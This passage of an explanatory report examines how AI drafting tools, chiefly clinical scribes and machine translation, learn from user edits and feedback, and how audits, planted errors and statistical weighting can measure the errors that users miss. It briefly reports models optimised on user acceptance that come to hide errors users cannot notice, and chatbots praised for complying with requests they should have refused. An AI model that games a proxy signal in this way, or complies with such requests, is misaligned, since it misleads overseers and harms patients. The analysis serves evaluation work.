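as long as k(1 − d) is below 1. With d at 30% and u at 2%, this is 1.5% when k is 0.5 and 15% when k is 1.2. So the result depends at least as much on how the model learns from errors as on how many the users catch.

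The realistic value of k probably depends on the kind of error. Random slips tend to disappear. If a few doctors misspell a drug's name in different ways, a model that writes the most likely spelling will get it right. Errors that many users share can become more common, like the soft abdomen that doctors reported in 70% of visits and the model reported in all of them. Mixing in expert-checked text would also weaken the loop, because users' errors would make up less of the training data.

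*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports an experiment on this question with an image classifier. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, with the model itself labelling either 50% or 80% of the samples. The model's bias towards labelling images as dogs grew in both cases, and grew faster at 80%. Overall accuracy still rose, by 2.4% in the 50% case and 1.6% in the 80% case, because the model had more data to learn from. A clinical tool could likewise improve on average while making one particular error more often, and an overall accuracy score would not reveal the increase.

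Drafts can also pass on tendencies that are not errors. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. People chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

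Another part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers had three AI models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using feedback that human experts had written at the time. Even when told to fix only the grammar, the models changed what the essays said and moved them all in a similar direction. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. If final texts keep the leanings of a model's draft, a developer who trains on them is partly training the model on its own output. Users are unlikely to correct these leanings, because no single sentence looks wrong.

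### Machine translation and small Wikipedias

No company seems to have published error rates over successive rounds of training on its users' texts. Machine translation is the closest thing to a documented loop, because people publish its output on the web, where developers collect training data. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that most of the translated web text in languages with little online text is machine output. The paper also names Wikipedia among the high-quality sources for training language models.

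Wikipedias in smaller languages often have too few people to correct such text. *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, Diff, reports that the Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles in May 2026 but only 84 editors active in the previous month, or about one for every 370 articles. The post also notes that in Indian languages, articles made with Wikimedia's translation tool are deleted less often than articles written from scratch. The translated articles may be better, but busy editors may also be less likely to check text that reads fluently.

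Some of the errors last for years. Diff's *An AI bot for polishing Malayalam Wikipedia articles* (2026) describes an article in which machine translation had turned the cricketer Everton Weekes into the Malayalam word for "weeks", and another that credited a textbook by an author named Lawn to "lawn", the grass. Nobody noticed, because the sentences read like good Malayalam. Training data collected from these pages in the meantime would have included the errors.

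Nobody has traced one of these errors from an article into a model and back into a new article. But Google's *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports a similar problem in translation. Its Greenlandic text contained a small amount of Danish, and the problem grew when the model trained on its own translations. The same happened with Nigerian Pidgin, where the data had become mixed with African-American Vernacular English.

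No users corrected or added anything in that training, so d and u were both zero and the simple formula predicts no change. The contamination grew anyway, so k was above 1. The researchers filtered out text that a program identified as the wrong language, along with translations that didn't match the original when translated back. This helped a lot in these two languages but made little difference in most others, perhaps because their data was less contaminated to begin with.

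Careful human review can keep many errors out, but it takes a lot of work. Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by the founder of the Open Knowledge Association, describes a project that pays translators by the hour to check AI translations for Wikipedia. In a study of 119 articles, the translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, and 5–6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine per article.

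Some errors still got through. Realtid cites a 404 Media report that Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the project's paid translators in the spring after finding invented material in their articles, including wrong citations. The founder says editors have flagged well under 1% of the articles, but the true error rate could be higher because that figure counts only errors somebody noticed.

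## Testing and correcting a user signal

A log entry for an accepted draft looks the same whether the draft was correct or the user missed an error. To find out how often each happens, a developer needs someone other than the user to check some of the drafts.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the developer draws a random sample of drafts, including some that users accepted. Experts compare each draft with the recording or other source material. They aren't told what the user did with the draft, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague signed a note unchanged may look less hard for faults. If the user edited the draft, the experts should see the original version, because the audit tests whether editing is a sign of a bad draft. The developer then compares the experts' findings with the user signal.

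Small and colleagues separated the two roles by having ten trainee doctors edit the hospital course summaries and eight senior physicians evaluate them.

Suppose experts audit 100 accepted drafts and find errors in 7. If p̂ is the share with errors and n is the number audited, a common formula for the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

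This gives a range of 3.4% to 13.7%, so the true error rate could be half or twice the observed one. With four times as many drafts, and 28 errors in 400, the range is about half as wide, from 4.9% to 9.9%.

The audit also has to cover edited drafts to show whether accepted drafts are less likely to contain errors. If experts find errors in 12 of 100 edited drafts and 7 of 100 accepted ones, the difference is 5 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from −3 to +13. A developer would need about 535 drafts of each kind to detect a difference of this size reliably. Developers would do best to sample the two kinds separately. Physicians in the Davis pilot left only 14.9% of notes unedited, so 100 notes drawn at random would include about 15 accepted ones.

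Auditors miss errors too. In the study of dictated notes, each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found. If the same is true here, 7 observed errors would mean there were about 9 real ones. Auditors should also record how much harm each error could do. Taylor and colleagues used a very short rating form, rather than a longer one that scores a document's overall quality, so that physicians could rate potential harm in many notes.

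An audit can also show where errors come from. Ekstrom proposes checking the software's steps in the order they run, first measuring speech recognition errors by language, accent and dialect, then checking whether the scribe attributed statements to the right speaker, and then looking for omissions in the note. A developer who knows only that notes are worse for one group of patients can't tell which step to fix.

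*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, includes an audit of this kind, although it tests an automated screen instead of a user signal. The screen rated 1,803 of 2,035 conversations good, 224 partly adequate and 8 inadequate. Experts assessed 45 conversations in detail and confirmed five critical events. Two clinicians also split the review of a random sample of 100 conversations that the screen had rated good. Even if reviewers find no problems in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 53 of the 1,803.

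### Planted errors

An audit measures the errors that remain, but it doesn't directly measure how many errors users caught. To measure the detection rate, a developer can put known errors into drafts and count how many of them users correct. Biro and colleagues did this with draft replies to patients.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a useful method for planting errors, although they used it to test AI models rather than people. They had a language model make minimal changes to good chatbot answers. It swapped cause and effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name with a related but wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, deleting a detail turned a command that removes inactive users from a database into one that removes every user. The model also rated how hard each error would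 be to spot.

A planted error has to be a real error, because users will look careless if they leave a harmless change alone. This is hard to ensure. The researchers checked 96 of the altered answers by hand and found that the change had made the answer wrong in 92.2% of the technical samples but only 59.4% of the creative writing samples.

Planted errors are safest in a simulated visit. If a user missed one in live use, the software would have to remove it before the text reached a patient's record or a court. Airports do something similar when they project fictional weapons onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and tell the screener straight afterwards that they weren't real. Users who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which is good for patients, but the measured detection rate would then overstate how often other users catch errors.

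Small tests are also imprecise here. If users correct 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate, d, is 30%, with a confidence interval from 18% to 45%. Combining this rate with the audit gives a rough estimate of how many drafts were wrong before review. The odds of an error among accepted drafts, 7 to 93, equal the odds among all drafts multiplied by (1 − d). With d at 30%, about 9.7% of all drafts contained an error.

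### Weighting corrections by the chance of detection

If users correct 30% of errors, 30 corrections imply about 100 errors. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims et al., 2017) develops the same idea for search engines, where people can click only on results they have looked at, and few people look far down the page. It weights each click by the inverse of the probability that the user looked at that result. If 90% of users look at the first result and 10% look at the tenth, a click on the first counts as about 1.1 clicks and a click on the tenth counts as 10. A search company can estimate these probabilities by swapping results at random and seeing how the clicks change.

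For edits, the probability of looking becomes the detection rate, and planted errors do the work of the swaps. If dᵢ is the chance that users notice error i, the estimated number of errors is

$$\hat N=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrections}}\frac{1}{d_i}$$

An error with a 30% chance of detection adds 1/0.3 to the sum if a user corrects it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds 0.3 × 1/0.3 = 1, so each error counts once. But the estimate is only as accurate as the detection rate. With the range of 18% to 45% from the test above, 30 corrections could correspond to between about 67 and 167 errors.

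The method fails for errors that users never notice. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 errors. Users catch half of the 60 visible ones, making 30 corrections, and never catch the other 40. A developer who planted only visible errors would divide 30 by 0.5 and estimate 60 errors in total. No weighting of the corrections can recover the other 40, because users never correct them.

Errors that users very rarely notice are almost as bad as errors they never notice. If there are 100 errors and users catch 2% of each kind, the estimated number of errors is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 70. One extra correction raises the estimate by 50.

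A correct estimate of the number of errors also doesn't make the corrections safe to train on. If the developer had planted both kinds of error in the right proportions, the average detection rate would be 30% and the estimate would be 100. But training on the 30 corrections, each with a weight of 3.3, would still teach the model only about visible errors. The developer needs examples from experts to teach it about the others.

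### Delayed outcomes

Some errors become apparent after the user signs the draft, when a pharmacist questions a dose, another clinician amends the note, or a judge can't find a cited case. These events are valuable evidence because they don't depend on how convincing the draft looked to the user.

Jinoos Yazdany's *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026), a talk at a workshop of the US National Academies, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She and her doctor decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If a doctor missed that line, the log would show an acceptance, but a later refill request might reveal the mistake.

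Delayed outcomes are too rare to be the main test. Suppose 2% of signed notes contain a serious error and one such error in 50 leads to an event that someone records. Then 10,000 notes yield 200 errors but only four recorded events. Detecting from recorded events that a new model had halved the error rate would take nearly 120,000 notes from each model. The developer also learns of these events months later, if at all, and they often have other causes.

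Sorin and Klang warn that later records can also agree with an error because it was copied into them. A medication list that repeats a wrong dose is therefore not independent evidence that the dose is correct.

### Repeating the tests after training

A signal that works before training may stop working once a developer trains a model on it. Meta had checked its Love reward only on models that hadn't been trained on it.

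The same thing can happen to a carefully measured detection rate. In the example below, each wrong draft contains one error and users edit only to fix errors. They catch 80% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones. Before training, half of the errors are easy and half are hard, so the average detection rate is 42.5%. The developer then trains the model on acceptance, which removes most of the easy errors and adds a few hard ones.

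| Per 1,000 drafts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 50 | 10 |
| Hard errors | 50 | 60 |
| Corrections by users | 42.5 | 11 |
| Acceptance rate | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Errors estimated with the old detection rate | 100 | 26 |
| Actual errors | 100 | 70 |
| Accepted drafts that are wrong | 6.0% | 6.0% |

According to the estimate, training removed three-quarters of the errors, but it actually removed 30%. Errors in the accepted drafts are as common as before. Weighting easy and hard errors separately would give the right answer, since 8/0.8 + 3/0.05 = 70, but only if users still catch the same share of each kind. They may well check less carefully as visible errors disappear, so the developer needs a new audit and new planted errors after each round of training.

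Hospitals can track changes in how doctors edit AI-written notes between audits. Yazdany's talk cites 2026 conference work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues that examines whether this editing changes over time, treating the history of the present illness separately from the assessment and plan. Separating them makes sense because the history mostly records what the patient said, while the assessment and plan depend more on the doctor's judgement. Less editing of the history might mean that the scribe records speech more accurately, while less editing of the plan might mean that doctors have begun to adopt the scribe's reasoning. Edit data can't confirm either explanation, but they can help hospitals decide what to check in the next audit.

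The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Yazdany directs AI monitoring, has built such tracking into a wider programme. According to UCSF's *Overview of Approach*, the health system chose its measures for scribes by starting with those in published studies and using a consensus process to pick feasible ones for immediate priorities such as safety, equity and workflow. The monitoring framework also covers automation bias and loss of skill, and the team is building language models to identify critical safety events in physicians' comments in the app.

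### Comparing ways of learning from edits

When a developer trains on edits, the choice of method matters a good deal. Misra and colleagues prove how close fine-tuning, preference pairs and rewards can each come to their ideal model, which minimizes the sum of the editing its drafts need and a penalty on drift.

The result for fine-tuning depends on γ, the chance that a user arrives at the best possible text from any draft. Let D be the gap between the original model and the ideal one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If γ is the same for every task, the gap between users' final texts and the ideal is at most

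$$(1-\gamma)\,D$$

If D is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, for example, editing reduces the gap to 0.35 or less. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the final texts, so its guarantee includes a term that grows with the remaining gap. More data makes the imitation more accurate but does not remove that term.

| Method | Main conditions | What more data can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Users often reach the best text, or the drafts start close to it | Performance close to the ideal, except for a shortfall that remains if users edit incompletely |
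| Preference pairs | Edits favour better texts in the right proportion, and the log covers the relevant range of texts | Performance as close to the ideal as desired |
| Rewards | The original model sometimes writes what the ideal model would, and edit cost is simple enough to predict | Performance as close to the ideal as desired, with a pessimistic cost estimate that is usually impractical to compute |

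All three results also assume that the model can represent the ideal. None of them helps with errors that users never notice, since these make γ zero and add nothing to the edit cost.

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger language model played the user. The simulated user had different hidden preferences for each kind of source article, such as bullet points or a respectful tone. Some logs came from thorough users, who applied every preference when editing, and others came from partial users, who applied only a few at a time. The logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each kind of user. The researchers then tested each model on 200 new tasks, always with thorough users. They didn't run the reward method because it was too hard to implement.

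The table gives the average number of edits divided by the length of the draft in words, so lower is better. A value above 1 means the user made more edits than the draft had words.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough logs | Summaries, partial logs | Emails, thorough logs | Emails, partial logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
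| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning behaved as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the editing that summaries needed when the logs came from users who edited thoroughly, but made almost no difference when they came from users who edited only partially. Training on preference pairs worked well for emails with both kinds of user. For summaries, it made the model worse than it was without training when the logs came from thorough users, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. These results are averages of three runs, and some varied widely between runs.

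The last row comes from the selection algorithm, which at task t picks the trained model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where C is the model's total edit cost so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has used it, and α controls how readily it tries the less tested models. This approach was never the best in any column. Its advantage is that it was never far from the best, with a worst gap of 0.16, about the same as training on both objectives at once. The worst gap was 0.58 for fine-tuning and 0.87 for preference pairs.

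Users in the logs may also differ from later users. The partial logs are one test of this, since thorough users did all the later editing. In another test, the researchers used a different language model to play the later users, and the overall pattern held. For summaries with thorough logs, fine-tuning reduced the edit cost from 0.85 to 0.49, while preference pairs raised it to 0.97.

This is encouraging, but the new users had the same hidden preferences as the old ones. A clinical tool trained on surgeons' edits and then sold to psychiatrists would be harder to adapt. The selection algorithm could help if one of its models suited psychiatrists, but it also relies only on edits, so it could select the model whose errors psychiatrists are least likely to notice.

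### Evidence for and against conversational feedback

Users of chat-based research and drafting tools often give feedback in their next message, for instance that the answer ignored half of the question. Such a message contains more information than a thumbs down, but researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from it.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. Feedback was common, and made up more than half of the messages later in conversations, but it was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

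Praise was also a poor indicator of good answers. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

The researchers then took 1,000 conversations containing a user complaint from each collection. A stronger model wrote new answers, either from the original question alone or from the question, the first answer and the complaint. On the LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the answer based on the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. Learning from the content of complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench.

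Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results understate the value of feedback because AI judges fail to recognise the improvement. Their September 2026 study used 2,000 answers with planted errors and 1,000 real conversations with complaints. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised each answer with and without the feedback, and an AI judge compared the two revisions. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the revision without it did not, so the judge should always have chosen the one with feedback.

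| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Small, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Large, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are strong evidence that feedback can help a model fix a problem and that AI judges often miss the fix. The results for real complaints are much weaker evidence, because another AI model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance would predict (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes by the model that checked the revisions.

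The study also tested whether models could use feedback they were shown, not whether training on it improved later answers. The feedback on planted errors was always right because it came from the same model that had planted them, whereas users can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. One would expect the drop from 48% to 19% in Liu and colleagues' comparison if the reward model couldn't recognise what the user had wanted. MT-Bench and WildBench also normally rely on AI judges, so the poor result on complex questions could partly be a measurement problem. It could equally be a real failure, because complaints about complex answers are often specific to one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard about half of the real feedback for this reason. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should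 be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues try to separate these cases instead of discarding them. Their method splits each message into single points and compares each point with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, as with a factual correction. It is a "Spec" if only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with a request for an analogy about kitchens. Unclear, conflicting or unrelated points are "Null", and the model learns nothing from them.

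Two small sets of added weights then learn from the different kinds of feedback while the original model stays fixed. The first set, the "Generalist", changes the model's default behaviour using only the Fixes. Let p_G be its probabilities for the next token, p_H the original model's probabilities when it can see the Fix, and p_B the original model's probabilities when it can't. Training minimises the average of

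$$D(p_G\,\|\,p_H)+\lambda\,D(p_G\,\|\,p_B)$$

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term teaches the model to act as if it had already received the correction, and the second limits other changes. The second set of weights, the "Specialist", reads the request and the Generalist's answer and decides whether an optional refinement is still missing. If so, it writes guidance and the Generalist revises its answer once.

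Li and colleagues report strong performance on two benchmarks of learning from feedback, MemoryBench and WildFB. Separating corrections from preferences seems right for professional tools, where correcting a wrong dose should change the model's behaviour for everyone but one user's preferred heading should not. But the method relies on the original model's own judgement to sort the feedback, with no outside check of the facts. If a doctor confidently "corrects" a dose that was right, the method could treat this as a Fix and build the error into the model's default behaviour. The method also has no separate category for ungrounded additions, which Jeong and colleagues filter out before training.

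### Combining user signals with checks of fact

Edits, ratings and complaints all depend on what the user noticed, so a developer needs other evidence of correctness. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends using the similarity between draft and final text as an indicator of workload, never of correctness. It pairs this indicator with software that detects changed names, negations and doses, with expert audits of a sample, and with structured ratings by reviewers.

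ACRP's *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal for regulatory documents written for drug companies. It combines the amount of editing with a quality index based on human and automated assessments across six dimensions. But in a single combined score, a large improvement in style can hide a small loss of accuracy. It would be safer to reject any new model that makes more serious errors in a blind audit, and to use edit rates only to choose among the models that pass.

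Automated checks can cover more text. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (2025) tested whether language models could judge if a medical text was consistent with its source, using 12 physicians' assessments of 840 AI-written texts for comparison. The best results approached expert level. A check against the source can't catch a mistake in the source itself, such as a misheard drug name in a transcript.

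AI checks also tend to miss some of the same errors as the models they check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model. It chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A check by a different model or a person is therefore likely to add more than a model's check of its own work.

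The share of errors that escape both users and an automated check also depends on how often they miss the same ones. Suppose users catch 30% of errors and the check catches 60%. If their misses were independent, 28% of errors would escape both. But suppose half of the errors are easy, and users catch 55% of these and the check 95%, while users catch only 5% of the other half and the check 25%. The average catch rates are the same, but about 37% of errors now escape both.

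A developer can still get a trustworthy error rate by using the cheap signals to support an audit instead of replacing it. Let f be 1 if a predictor based on edits, ratings and automated checks flags a draft as wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let e be the experts' verdict, coded in the same way. The estimated error rate is

$$\text{average of } f \text{ over all drafts}+\text{average of }(e-f)\text{ over the audited drafts}$$

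Suppose the predictor flags 8% of 100,000 drafts. Experts check a random sample of 400 and find 40 wrong drafts. The predictor flagged 24 of those and 6 correct drafts, or 30 in total. It therefore undercounts wrong drafts in the sample by (40 − 30)/400 = 2.5 percentage points, and adding this to the 8% gives an estimate of 10.5%, give or take 2.3 points. The audit alone would give 10%, give or take 2.9 points, and would need about 660 drafts to be as precise as the combined estimate. If the user signals turn out to be worthless, the combined estimate is less precise but still not biased towards what users like, as long as the experts judge correctly.

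Expert time is the main cost of an audit. Nurse practitioners in Jeong and colleagues' study took 18 minutes per judgement. At that rate, 100 drafts take 30 hours and 400 take 120. If an hour costs $100, those audits cost $3,000 and $12,000, and the comparison of 535 accepted with 535 edited drafts costs about $32,000. Whole notes probably take longer, since each judgement in the study concerned a single edit. Audits also require the developer to keep some recordings until the experts have finished, which means asking patients for permission and protecting the data for longer.

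Automated checks cost far less per draft, but false alarms take up people's time. If 10% of drafts are wrong, and a check flags 60% of those and 5% of the correct ones, 43% of its warnings are false. At Abridge's reported volume of 100 million conversations a year, that would be 4.5 million false warnings. Users who see too many false warnings may start to ignore warnings.

These sums are small for a large company that wants only one overall error rate, but they grow quickly if it wants to know how the tool performs for particular groups of patients. Auditing 100 drafts for each combination of 20 specialties and three languages would take 1,800 hours, most of a year's full-time work for one clinician. Each of the 60 results would still be as uncertain as the first example, in which 7 errors in 100 drafts were consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3.4% to 13.7%.
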